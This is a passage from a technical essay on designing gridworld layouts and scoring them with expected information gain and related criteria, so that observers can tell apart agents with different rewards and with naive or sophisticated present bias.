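The naive agent should set out for V but stop at D2, so the route to V needs a junction, J, with D2 close by and V further on. If D2 is one step from J, it is worth 4/2 = 2 there. V must be worth less than that at J, so 9/(1 + b) < 2, where b is the number of steps from J to V. This requires b > 3.5, and with b = 4, V is worth 9/5 = 1.8 at J. The agent must also prefer V when it starts. Starting one step before J is enough, since V is worth 9/6 = 1.5 there and D2 is worth 4/3 = 1.33.

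The sophisticated agent foresees the stop at D2 and needs a detour, but the grid restricts how long the detour can be. If the agent moves only up, down, left or right and the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes it to a cell of the other colour. A route therefore has an even number of steps if its two ends share a colour and an odd number if they don't, so all routes between the same two cells differ in length by an even number. If the short route to V takes 9 steps, the detour can take 9, 11 or 13, but never 10. A 9-step detour would leave the V-lover indifferent, and it would take the detour half the time by chance, so the shortest useful detour is two steps longer than the direct route.

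D1 gives the D-lover an alternative to D2. If J is s steps from the start, D2 is s + 1 steps away, so D1 must be at most s steps away to be nearer. But D1 also attracts the sophisticated agent, who must still prefer V, which is s + 6 steps away by the detour. With D1 at s steps, this requires 9/(s + 7) > 4/(s + 1), or s > 3.8. Setting s = 4 would satisfy every inequality, but the sophisticated agent would then prefer the detour by only 0.02, so the worked layout uses s = 5.

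The start, S, is at (0, 0), with J at (0, 5), D2 at (−1, 5), V at (3, 6) and D1 at (0, −5). The short route runs six steps north and three east. The detour runs four steps east, six north and one west, reaching V from the east, well away from D2. Every other cell is a wall (#).

```
y =  6    #   .   .   .   V   .
y =  5    D2  J   #   #   #   .
y =  4    #   .   #   #   #   .
y =  3    #   .   #   #   #   .
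y =  2    #   .   #   #   #   .
y =  1    #   .   #   #   #   .
y =  0    #   S   .   .   .   .
y = -1    #   .   #   #   #   #
y = -2    #   .   #   #   #   #
y = -3    #   .   #   #   #   #
y = -4    #   .   #   #   #   #
y = -5    #   D1  #   #   #   #

x =      -1   0   1   2   3   4
```

The agent is not allowed to turn back, so it has a choice in only two cells, S and J. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, uses the same rule in its later grids.

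### The four paths

The table gives the value of each option as the agents see it from the start.

| Option | Steps | V-lover | D-lover | Both hyperbolic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V by the short route | 9 | 5.67 | 2.52 | 0.90 |
| V by the detour | 11 | 5.12 | 2.28 | 0.75 |
| D1 | 5 | 3.10 | 6.96 | 0.67 |
| D2 | 6 | 2.94 | 6.62 | 0.57 |

The V-lover takes the short route. At J it values V at 7.33 and D2 at 3.80, so it continues to V. The D-lover goes south to D1.

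The naive agent sets off north, as the V-lover does. V has a higher value than D2 all the way up the corridor, with 1.5 against 1.33 in the last cell before J. At J, D2 has the higher value, with 2.0 against 1.8, so the agent turns west.

The sophisticated agent reasons backwards, as Collins puts it in *Sophisticated present bias*, starting at J. It knows that it would turn west there and end up at D2, so the short route is worth only 0.57 to it. D1 is worth 0.67 and reaching V by the detour is worth 0.75, so it takes the detour.

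No consistent agent would choose either of the biased agents' paths, whatever values it gave to V and D, because D1 is always a better way to get D than D2, and the short route is always a better way to get V than the detour. The D-lover's path is easier to misread, because an impatient consistent agent with the V-lover's values but a discount factor below 0.82 also goes to D1.

### Taking the layout apart

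Each part of the layout keeps at least two of the agents on separate paths, and the designer can see this by removing or moving one part at a time.

| Change | V-lover | D-lover | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | V, short route | D1 | D2 | V, detour |
| Remove D1 | V, short route | D2 | D2 | V, detour |
| Close the detour | V, short route | D1 | D2 | D1 |
| Lengthen the detour to 13 steps | V, short route | D1 | D2 | D1 |
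| Move D2 three steps from J | V, short route | D1 | V, short route | V, short route |
| Build a wall between J and V | V, detour | D1 | V, detour | V, detour |

Without D1, the D-lover has to walk north for its reward, along exactly the same path as the naive agent. D1 has to be five steps from the start. At six steps, it would be as far away as D2, and the D-lover would have no reason to prefer either one. At four steps, D1 would be worth 0.80 to the sophisticated agent, which would go there instead of taking the detour.

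Closing the detour effectively leaves the sophisticated agent with a choice between two donuts, and it takes the nearer one. Lengthening the detour from 11 steps to 13 has the same result, because V is then worth 9/14 = 0.64, slightly less than D1. The parity rule makes 13 the next possible length after 11, so the designer can't lengthen the detour by a single step.

When D2 is three steps from J, it is worth only 1.0 at J, against 1.8 for V. The naive agent walks on, and the sophisticated agent foresees that it would walk on too, so neither behaves differently from the V-lover. This is true for any k, because an agent turns off at J only if it values V at less than (1 + 4k)/(1 + 3k) times D, and such an agent would have gone to D1 in the first place. When D2 is two steps from J, a naive agent can lapse if k is above 1, but no values of V, D and k produce all four paths.

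The wall between J and V changes where the naive agent ends up, even though it blocks a stretch that the agent never walks on the original layout. The agent heads north there only because it believes it will carry on to V. When the wall makes that impossible, its best option is the detour, so it takes that route and reaches the goal.

### How special the numbers are

An observer rarely knows in advance that an agent values V at 9 and D at 4, so the designer needs to know which other values would work. The sophisticated agent prefers the detour to D1 if V/(1 + 11k) > D/(1 + 5k). Both hyperbolic agents would turn off at J if D/(1 + k) > V/(1 + 4k). Together these give

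(1 + 11k)/(1 + 5k) < V/D < (1 + 4k)/(1 + k).

The naive agent also has to set out for V, which requires V/D to be above (1 + 9k)/(1 + 5k), but this is a weaker condition than the lower limit. At k = 1, V/D has to be between 2.0 and 2.5, so if D is worth 4, V has to be worth between 8 and 10.

| Value of V, with D = 4 and k = 1 | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.67 | D1 | D1 |
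| 6.67 to 8 | D2 | D1 |
| 8 to 10 | D2 | V, detour |
| Above 10 | V, short route | V, short route |

Between 6.67 and 8, the layout still exposes the naive agent but makes the sophisticated one look like a D-lover. Above 10 it exposes neither, because an agent that wants V this much won't give in to temptation at J. A demonstration that used only agents from the 8-to-10 band would therefore have shown only the most favourable cases.

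The range of V/D also depends on k. At k = 0.25 the lower limit is 1.67 and the upper limit is 1.60, so no values of V and D produce all four paths. With discounting this shallow, an agent willing to walk 11 steps for V is also willing to walk past D2. The two limits are equal at k = 1/3, and for every larger k some values of V and D produce all four paths. If V and D stay at 9 and 4, all four paths appear for every k above 5/7 (about 0.71). There is no upper limit on k, because V is worth 2.25 times as much as D and the detour is only 2.2 times as long as the walk to D1. When k is uncertain, mild discounting is therefore a greater risk to the design than severe discounting.

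Moving V further beyond J widens the range. If V is six steps past J, the short route takes 11 steps and the detour takes 13. At k = 1 the range runs from 2.33 to 3.5, more than twice as wide as before, and a range still exists for k down to 0.18. But the original values of 9 and 4 have a ratio of 2.25, which is now too low, so a sophisticated agent with those values takes D1. The new layout suits agents who like V much more than D.

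These limits assume that the agents make no mistakes. With softmax noise, mistakes are most likely when the options are closest in value. Here, that is the sophisticated agent's choice between the detour, with a value of 0.75, and D1, with a value of 0.67. α has to be about 28 for the agent to choose the detour ten times as often as D1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten, so a value of α means little unless the designer also states the size of the rewards.

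### Additions for other hypotheses

The worked layout separates four agents, but some of the other planners in the catalogue can take the same paths. A D-lover who does not know about D1 walks north to D2, just as the naive agent does. The straight corridor between S and D1 helps rule out this explanation, because the walker can see D1 from the start. A bend in the corridor would bring the ambiguity back. An experimenter could also begin with an episode in which the walker visits D1.

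To detect a false belief directly, the designer can add a closed end point, N, at the end of a blind alley off the detour, placed so that the walker can see it is closed only from inside the alley. A walker who likes N and thinks it is open goes in and comes back out, so the rule against turning back needs an exception here. The sophisticated agent on its way to V walks past the alley. However, a walker who stays out may dislike N or suspect that it is closed. Evans and colleagues found the same trade-off in their model's inferences about Beth's route when the Noodle Shop was closed. If she believed it was open, her path was most plausible when she also liked it a lot, but if she didn't believe it was open, her path gave no information about how much she liked it. A second episode, with N visibly open, would separately measure how much the walker likes N.

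Testing whether an agent misjudges risk requires a hazard beside the short route. The textbook's Hiking Problem puts the start cell just above a row of cells that represent a steep hill. The hiker can reach a peak with a reward of 10 in five steps along the edge of the hill or in nine steps by a safer route. Falling gives a reward of −10, and each step gives −0.1. If moves never fail, the hiker takes the edge. If each move has a 0.1 chance of sending the hiker sideways, the best first move is towards the longer route.

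The designer of the worked layout could also put a pit beside the short route that ends the walk with no reward. The detour's two extra steps reduce the value of V to the V-lover by 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, so it should take the short route if the risk of falling into the pit is less than that. If the true risk is 5 per cent, an agent that estimates it correctly takes the short route, while an underconfident agent that estimates it at 15 per cent takes the detour. If the true risk is 15 per cent, the detour is the correct choice, and an overconfident agent that estimates the risk at 5 per cent takes the short route. Detecting both errors therefore takes two layouts, one with a true risk below 9.75 per cent and one with a true risk above it. Neither should contain D2, because the sophisticated agent would then have a separate reason to take the detour.

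An agent with a planning horizon of five to eight steps can't see V from its starting position, so it goes to D1, as the D-lover does. Making the reward at V ten times as large separates the two. The other four agents then all take the short route to V, including the D-lover, for whom V is now worth 40, and only the short-horizon agent still goes to D1.

### Present bias on any graph

The same effects occur outside grids. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a set of points joined by one-way links, each with a cost. The agent must get from a start s to a target t at the lowest total cost. It discounts like the people with the film coupon, counting the next link's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by a present-bias factor β between 0 and 1. Like any naive agent, it picks the path that seems to have the lowest cost, follows one link, and repeats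 the calculation from the new point.

In their first example β is 1/2, and the agent has three possible paths.

| Path | Costs of the links | True total | As seen from s | As seen from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | |
| s–c–d–t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s–c–e–t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent goes to c, intending to continue through d. At c the low-cost link to e looks better, so the agent changes its plan and ends up on the highest-cost path of the three. Point c is similar to J because at both the agent meets an option that is immediately attractive but worse overall, and a distant observer could have predicted the change of plan from the costs alone.

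A sophisticated agent would take the same path on this graph. It foresees the turn at c and so puts the cost of that direction at 17, which is still less than the 18 it sees for the first path. The graph therefore reveals present bias without showing whether the agent expects it. If the link from s to a cost 14.5, the first path's perceived cost from s would be 16.5. The naive agent would still go to c, expecting a cost of 16, while the sophisticated agent would go to a. Only a cost between 14 and 15 for that link separates the two agents, just as only some detour lengths do on the grid.

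A designer can't simply copy distances from the grid to this model. Kleinberg and Oren's discounting applies the same factor, β, to every future step, so an agent with this bias would compare 4β with 9β at J and continue to V. To tempt the agent, the designer has to deliver D2's reward on the move that leaves J. The agent then compares 4 with 9β and turns toward D2 if β is below 0.44.

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, extend the model to agents who foresee their bias, including agents who misjudge how strong it is. On the worked layout, an agent with k = 1 takes the detour if it believes its k is above 0.71, because it then expects to turn off at J. An agent whose real k is 0.5 but who believes it is 1 also takes the detour, although it would have walked past D2. The detour shows that an agent expects to give in, but not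 that it would. To tell these two agents apart, the designer can remove D1 and the detour. Both agents then have to walk north, and only the one with k = 1 stops at D2.

On the worked layout, one unbroken range of V/D produces all four paths. In the extended model, the rewards that work can form a very large number of separate intervals. Kleinberg and colleagues construct graphs on which a sophisticated agent sets out for a goal with a certain reward but refuses to set out for a larger one, because the larger reward would make its later self accept a difficult stretch that its earlier self wants to avoid. A designer who has checked two values on a complicated layout therefore cannot assume that everything between them works.

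### Corridors with many exits

A single lapse at J might be an accident, but Kleinberg and Oren describe a structure that makes a naive agent repeat its mistake. They base it on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel day after day. The structure can be laid out as a corridor with six doors, where the agent must leave by one of them. Walking has no cost, and each door costs 1.5 times as much as the one before. With β = 1/2, the next door always appears to cost 0.75 times as much as the present one. The naive agent therefore passes the first five doors, planning each time to use the next, and leaves by the sixth at a cost of 7.59 instead of 1 at the first.

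The sophisticated agent works backwards from the sixth door. It would wait at the fifth, since half of 7.59 is less than 5.06, and leave at the fourth, because 3.38 is less than half of 7.59. By the same reasoning, it would wait at the third, leave at the second and wait at the first, so it leaves by the second door and incurs a penalty of 1.5. A consistent agent leaves by the first. This corridor separates the three types and gives five chances to identify the naive agent in one episode.

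If the last door is removed, leaving five, the same calculation makes the sophisticated agent leave by the first door, as the consistent agent does, so the corridor no longer distinguishes the two. Collins gives an example with three options, a library fine of $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. At β = 1/2, the naive borrower ends up paying $25, while the sophisticated one pays $10 at once, as an unbiased borrower would.

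An observer also needs a model that allows for long delays. The textbook simulates an agent that leaves a task until the last possible day. With two days left, an observer who assumes the agent is consistent puts the probability that it will do the work at the last minute at 0.005, because the agent seems not to care about the task. An observer whose models include naive discounting puts the probability at about 0.2. When the agent finally does the work, the first observer has to conclude that its behaviour was extremely noisy all along.

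### Helping the agent or exposing its bias

Kleinberg and Oren also remove parts of a graph, but to help the agent finish. In their example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects for a reward that she values at 16. Her effort in a week is 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two, and β is 1/2. She puts both projects off until the last week, then drops the course because the effort of 9 exceeds the reward's discounted value of 8. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she can no longer reach the last week with both projects left, and she finishes. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) studies the related problem of removing choices so that the agent completes particular tasks along the way.

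The equivalent change on the worked layout is to remove D2. The naive and sophisticated agents then both walk straight to V, which is good for them, but an observer can't tell either from the V-lover. A layout that protects agents from their bias usually hides it, so a designer who wants to learn about the bias has to leave the temptation in place.

Removing options can also backfire. Kleinberg and Oren give a graph on which the agent reaches the goal only because a route it will never complete stays open. They compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert performer, finds the work too much, and still gets something out of playing casually. Without the original hope, this person would never have started. The naive agent's behavior also depends on an unused route in the case of the wall between J and V, but there closing the route helps the agent reach V.

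The size of the steps also matters. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task that costs three quarters of its reward, for a population whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task comes in one piece, 25 per cent of people complete it. This rises to 50 per cent if the designer divides it into two pieces of the best sizes, and to 63 per cent with three. So when walking itself has a cost, an agent that refuses to cross one large cell may cross the same distance in several small ones.

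Finally, a single layout can measure the strength of a bias only roughly. Kleinberg and Oren prove that on any graph, as β runs from 0 to 1, naive agents take at most as many different paths as the graph has links, because each change of path abandons some link for good. Their proof relies on costs being linear in β and does not carry over directly to 1/(1 + kn), but in the worked layout, with V at 9 and D at 4, naive agents still take only two paths. They walk to V if k is below 0.71 and stop at D2 if it is above. Lowering the reward at D2 from 4 to 3 moves that boundary to k = 2, so an agent that stops at D2 when the reward is 4 but walks past it when the reward is 3 must have a k between 0.71 and 2.

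## Measuring how much a layout can reveal

A list of the paths each agent takes shows whether a layout separates the agents. It doesn't help a designer choose between two layouts that each separate only some of them, and it becomes hard to read once the agents make mistakes and can end up almost anywhere. The designer then needs a score, and the usual choice is expected information gain, the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty from watching an episode. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) derived this measure from Claude Shannon's theory of information and applied it to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

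### Two ways to calculate the same number

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the observer gives each possible agent θ the probability P(θ), the entropy is

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ).

The entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely agents, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out. It falls to zero when the observer is certain which agent is acting.

Once the observer has seen a trajectory τ, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities for the agents, with an entropy H(θ|τ). The designer doesn't know in advance which trajectory will occur, and so averages over all of them, weighting each by its overall probability P(τ):

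EIG = H(θ) − Σ P(τ) H(θ|τ)

This is the entropy before the episode minus the expected entropy after it. It can also be written as the average of log₂[P(θ|τ)/P(θ)] over agents and trajectories drawn together. By Bayes' rule, P(θ|τ)/P(θ) equals P(τ|θ)/P(τ), and substituting one ratio for the other gives

EIG = H(τ) − Σ P(θ) H(τ|θ).

H(τ) is the uncertainty about the path when the agent is unknown, and H(τ|θ) is the uncertainty when the agent is known. An informative layout therefore makes the path hard to predict for someone who doesn't know the agent and easy to predict for someone who does. A fork where every agent chooses at random raises both terms equally, so it adds no information about the agent.

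Rainforth, Foster and colleagues give both forms in their 2023 review of the field, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*. They point out that when an experiment has few possible outcomes, a designer can enumerate them. The worked layout has only four possible outcomes.

It follows from the formulas that the gain can't exceed the observer's initial entropy or the logarithm of the number of possible paths. A map with only two paths therefore never gives more than 1 bit. The first limit makes every score depend on the prior. An observer who is already 97 per cent sure that the agent is the V-lover, with 1 per cent on each of the others, can gain at most 0.24 bits from any layout. Scores for different layouts are comparable only if the designer uses the same prior for all of them.

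Expected information gain can also be defined in terms of forecasts, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains. Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each agent and is scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. The expected information gain is how much seeing the trajectory improves that score on average.

### Scoring the worked layout

Suppose the four agents are equally likely and make no mistakes. Each agent then takes one path with certainty, so H(τ|θ) is zero and the score is the entropy of the paths.

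| Layout | Agents that share a path | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| As built | None | 2 bits |
| D1 removed | D-lover and naive, both to D2 | 1.5 bits |
| Detour closed | D-lover and sophisticated, both to D1 | 1.5 bits |
| D1 removed and detour closed | D-lover, naive and sophisticated, all to D2 | 0.81 bits |
| D2 moved three steps from J | V-lover, naive and sophisticated, all to V by the short route | 0.81 bits |

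With D1 removed, for example, half the episodes end at D2, and a quarter follow each of the two routes to V. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. In the last two rows, the agents split three to one, which gives ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.81 bits.

We now add softmax noise with α = 10, applied to the routes' noiseless values. The agents have a choice at only two cells, the start and J. At the start, the naive agent compares 0.90 for going north, 0.75 for the detour and 0.67 for D1. The sophisticated agent expects to end up at D2 if it goes north, so it values going north at 0.57, and its other two values are the same. At J, both agents compare 2.0 for D2 with 1.8 for V, and each turns off to D2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. Multiplying the probabilities at the two cells gives the following table.

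| Agent | V, short route | V, detour | D1 | D2 | Entropy of the path (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-lover | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.04 |
| D-lover | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
| Naive | 0.090 | 0.169 | 0.073 | 0.667 | 1.41 |
| Sophisticated | 0.012 | 0.624 | 0.271 | 0.092 | 1.33 |
| Agent unknown | 0.275 | 0.199 | 0.329 | 0.197 | 1.97 |

The average entropy for a known agent is 0.744 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.965 − 0.744 = 1.22 bits. Noise removes almost two fifths of the original 2 bits. Using noiseless values is a simplification, but it changes the result little. If the agents also allowed for their own later mistakes when valuing the route north, the gain would be 1.19 bits.

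Nearly all of the loss comes from the two biased agents. Hyperbolic discounting brings the values of their options close together. The gap between their best and second-best options is never more than 0.2, while for the consistent agents it is always more than 0.3. The biased agents therefore make far more mistakes at the same α.

The first form of the definition gives the same total and also shows which paths are informative. Seeing the agent take the short route to V reduces the observer's uncertainty by 1.50 bits and puts the probability that the agent is the V-lover at 91 per cent. Seeing it walk to D1 reduces the uncertainty by only 0.97 bits, because it could still be a sophisticated agent (21 per cent) or a naive one (6 per cent) that went there by mistake.

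These figures hold only if the observer records the whole route. An observer who notes only the end point can't distinguish the V-lover's walk from the sophisticated agent's detour, and the expected gain falls from 1.22 bits to 0.85.

### Information about rewards and information about biases

Two of the variants score 0.81 bits, but an observer would learn quite different things from them. To see this, divide each agent's description into R, the end point it values more, and B, the way it plans. The total information then splits exactly into two parts:

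I(R, B; τ) = I(R; τ) + I(B; τ | R)

I(R; τ) measures how much the observer learns about the reward from the trajectory. I(B; τ | R) measures how much an observer who already knows the reward learns about the bias from the trajectory. The designer calculates this second quantity separately for each value of R and averages the results, as *Learning Predictive Interactions Using Information Gain and Bayesian Network Scoring* does in its definition of conditional information gain.

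When D2 is three steps from J, the three agents that walk to V are exactly the three that value it more, so all 0.81 bits are information about the reward.

If the designer instead removes D1 and the detour, only the V-lover reaches V. The observer starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the reward, since three of the four agents prefer V. A walk to V removes this uncertainty, but three walks in four end at D2. Two of the three agents that end there also prefer V, so a walk to D2 leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty about the reward is therefore ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits. The observer gains roughly 0.12 bits of information about the reward and 0.69 about the bias.

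The next table shows the same split for all the variants, with and without noise. It also includes a plain fork with one V and one D, each five steps from the start, and no other routes.

| Layout | Reward, no noise | Bias, no noise | Reward, α = 10 | Bias, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| D1 removed | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Detour closed | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
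| D1 removed and detour closed | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| D2 moved three steps from J | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Plain fork | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Without noise, the worked layout is as good as the plain fork for learning rewards and far better for learning biases, so a designer has no reason to use the fork. With noise, the worked layout gives only 0.49 bits about the reward, compared with 0.65 when D2 is moved away and the full 0.81 at the fork. The temptation and the extra routes create close decisions, where most of the mistakes happen. At the fork, a biased agent compares 1.5 with 0.67, so it almost never errs. The best map for learning what an agent values may therefore have no temptation, even though a map for learning biases needs one.

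The 0.07 bits about bias that appear when D2 is out of reach don't contradict this. In these examples the discounting agents make more mistakes than the V-lover at the same α, which gives the observer weak evidence about bias. That evidence would disappear if the biased agents made mistakes as rarely as the consistent ones.

*Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) makes stating the scientific goal the first step of design. The goal is usually either to tell models apart or to estimate the parameters of one model. On a grid, the designer also has to say whether the goal concerns rewards, biases or both. Maximising total information would rank the worked layout above the fork even if the goal were only to learn which end point people prefer, as it might be for a recommendation system.

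The split can mislead if the list of agents links reward and bias. Suppose the designer takes it in the opposite order and first measures what the path reveals about the bias. With D2 out of reach and no noise, the result is 0.31 bits, because only the D-lover goes to D1 and the only D-lover on the list is consistent. If the list also contains a naive and a sophisticated D-lover, and all six agents are equally likely, the layout gives 1 bit about the reward and none about the bias in either order. A designer who wants to measure the two separately should pair every reward with every kind of planner.

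### Other ways to score a layout

Measures other than expected information gain can also be used to score a layout. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians disagree about what counts as a measure of information, and sets out minimal requirements for one. Under those requirements, measuring the information in an experiment amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratios vary. These are the same ratios that multiply the observer's odds after each path. Scores that meet the requirements can still weigh large and small ratios differently, which matters when a layout separates some agents well and others badly.

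| Layout, α = 10 | Expected information gain (bits) | Right agent named | Smallest pairwise divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 1.22 | 81% | 0.34 |
| D1 removed | 1.08 | 71% | 0.16 |
| Detour closed | 1.02 | 69% | 0.10 |
| D2 moved three steps from J | 0.73 | 54% | 0 |
| D1 removed and detour closed | 0.63 | 50% | 0 |

The designer can score a layout by **the probability of naming the right agent**, where the observer names the agent with the highest posterior probability after each path. This score is easy to explain and suits a study that must end with one verdict for each person, but it ignores any change in the probabilities that doesn't alter the verdict. For example, suppose there are four equally likely agents and no noise. A map that sends two agents one way and two the other gives 1 bit of information, and a map that splits them three to one gives 0.81 bits, yet the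 observer names the right agent half the time on both. The even split is the better start if a second episode will follow.

The two scores can lead to nearly the same design. In *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification*, Hainy, Price and colleagues (2022) chose the best times to observe an epidemic to tell four models of its spread apart. For any given method of calculation, minimising the error rate and maximising information gave almost the same times. With a single observation, the best time under either score was less than a day after the start. The error rate was then about 55 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for an observation halfway through the ten days. Hainy and colleagues prefer the error rate because it is easier to estimate. It requires only that the most probable model is ranked first, while information gain requires accurate probabilities. They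 also mention a version that weights each kind of error differently, which would suit a designer who considers it worse to mistake a lapse for a preference than to confuse two kinds of discounter.

The error rate can also reflect weaknesses in the analysis. In *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, Melinscak and Bach (2020) simulate data from each candidate design, run the analysis planned for the real data, and score the design by the errors. On the worked layout, an analysis that uses only end points identifies the right agent 66 per cent of the time instead of 81 per cent. It never identifies the sophisticated agent, because the V-lover is always the more probable explanation of a walk that ends at V.

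A layout with a high average can still barely separate some pair of agents. The **smallest pairwise divergence** detects this. For each pair, the designer treats the two agents as equally likely and calculates the expected information gain for that pair alone. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits, when the two agents behave identically, to 1 bit, when they never take the same path. The layout's score is the lowest value over all the pairs.

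On the worked layout, the naive and sophisticated agents are the hardest pair to tell apart, with a divergence of 0.34 bits. Removing D1 lowers the total gain by only 12 per cent, from 1.22 bits to 1.08, but it more than halves the smallest divergence, because the D-lover and the naive agent now both usually walk to D2. The smallest divergence is a suitable criterion for a study that must distinguish every pair of agents on its list. If no available layout can separate two of the agents, every layout scores zero and the criterion can't rank them, so the designer should merge such agents first.

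**T-optimality.** Expected information gain and pairwise divergence compare agents with particular values, or averages over a prior. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion in 1975 that lets the rival explanation choose its own best values. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, call their paper fundamental and use the criterion to compare regression curves. If η₀(x) is the prediction of the model assumed to be true, at a measurement point x, and η₁(θ₁, x) is the prediction of its rival with parameters θ₁, the score of a design ξ is

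T(ξ) = min over θ₁ of ∫ [η₀(x) − η₁(θ₁, x)]² dξ(x).

The designer searches for the measurements on which the rival fits worst even after adjusting its parameters as well as it can.

On a grid, the prediction could be the probability that a walk ends at D2. If there is no noise and the true agent is naive, the worked layout scores 1, because a consistent agent never ends at D2, whatever it values. Removing D1 lowers the score to 0, because a consistent agent that likes D best then walks to D2, just as the naive agent does. A designer who compared the naive agent only with the V-lover would miss this problem, because those two still take different paths.

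Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, emphasise that T-optimality is asymmetric, because one model has to be assumed true. In the worked layout, reversing the roles changes the score from 1 to 0. If the V-lover is the true agent and the naive agent is the rival, the rival can value V at more than 10 and walk straight there too. T-optimality therefore suits a study that defends one specific claim, such as "this person gives in to temptation", against a sceptic who may adjust the alternative freely. Squared differences suit measurements on a scale. For outcomes such as whole paths, Harman and Müller note an extension that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

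**Information per step.** Because long walks take time, a designer may want to divide the expected gain by the average length of an episode. Without noise, the worked layout gives 2 bits in an average of 7.75 steps, or 0.26 bits per step. Closing the detour lowers the gain to 1.5 bits but shortens the average walk to 6.25 steps, so the rate falls only to 0.24. A fork with V and D one step from the start gives a higher rate, 0.81 bits per step, but it cannot distinguish a naive agent from a sophisticated one, however many walks are observed. The ratio is useful for choosing among layouts that already separate every pair the study needs, provided the designer also counts the fixed time it takes to explain each new map.

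### A comparison on decision trees

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these criteria on the same set of designs. The task, Mouselab-MDP, is a planning problem on a tree instead of a grid. Each node below the root holds a hidden reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4. The agent can click on a node to see its reward, and each click subtracts 1 from the agent's total. When the agent stops clicking, it chooses a path from the root to a leaf.

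All the agents were simulated. They differed in their planning horizon, which was one, two or three clicks ahead, and in some comparisons in whether they could remember two or five revealed rewards. The designs differed in the number of levels and in whether each node had two or three branches. Dubey and colleagues calculated the exact posterior for every simulated dataset and also trained a neural network to approximate the scores.

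The smallest tree, with two levels and two branches, gave no information. The rules of the task explain this if the two levels are the root and a pair of leaves, and the four rewards are equally likely. An agent that doesn't click expects 0. After one click, it takes the revealed leaf if the reward is 2 or 4 and the other leaf otherwise, so it expects 1.5, or 0.5 after subtracting the click's cost of 1. A second click would also cost 1 but improve the choice by at most 0.5. Since looking further ahead makes no difference, agents with all three horizons assign the same values to every option, and more data from this tree would not help distinguish them.

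The results below cover six of the eight trees in Dubey and colleagues' larger comparison. Each dataset contained ten trajectories. The information gain scores appear to use natural logarithms, so one unit would be 1.44 bits. The researchers use posterior probabilities to calculate the smallest divergence.

| Tree | Information gain | Right horizon named, 75 datasets | Right horizon named, separate exact check | Smallest pairwise divergence |
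|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels, 2 branches | 0.000 | 33% | 33% | 0.000 |
| 3 levels, 2 branches | 0.409 | 67% | 67% | 0.145 |
| 4 levels, 2 branches | 0.566 | 72% | 100% | 0.168 |
| 5 levels, 2 branches | 0.670 | 79% | 100% | 0.420 |
| 6 levels, 2 branches | 0.739 | 83% | 67% | 0.007 |
| 4 levels, 3 branches | 0.663 | 85% | 100% | 0.387 |

The six-level tree has the highest expected information gain, but it missed one in three horizons in the separate check, while the five-level tree identified them all. Dubey and colleagues conclude that information gain and accurate recovery favour different designs, and that no tree is best for every purpose.

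Their evidence for a conflict with recovery accuracy is weaker than it looks. The accuracies in the separate check are all multiples of one third, as they would be if each horizon had supplied a single dataset, and another of their tables gives the six-level tree 100 per cent for the same kinds of agent. Over 75 datasets, the six-level tree does better than the five-level one and trails the three-branch tree by only 62 correct answers to 64. A larger sample also changes the result when the observer has to infer horizon and memory together. In the small check, a four-level tree beats a five-level one by what looks like six correct answers to five. Over 120 datasets, the observer is right 88 per cent of the time with the five-level tree and 80 per cent with the four-level tree, which matches the order of their information gains.

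One of their cases also shows that accuracy is meaningful only as an average over all the types that the observer had to consider. The two-level tree gives no information, so the posterior must be a six-way tie, and accuracy over all six types is exactly one in six. Yet for agents with a horizon of one and a memory of two, the tree's recovery accuracy is 100 per cent. Dubey and colleagues suggest that small trees are often enough to identify simple strategies, but this result probably arises because the program breaks ties in favour of the first type on its list.

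The conflict with efficiency is clearer. The five-level tree gave the most information in total for five of the six types, but a three-level or four-level tree gave the most per click for every type. An experimenter who pays participants by the minute should therefore choose a different tree than an experimenter who can see each participant only once.

### Unknown noise and unknown values

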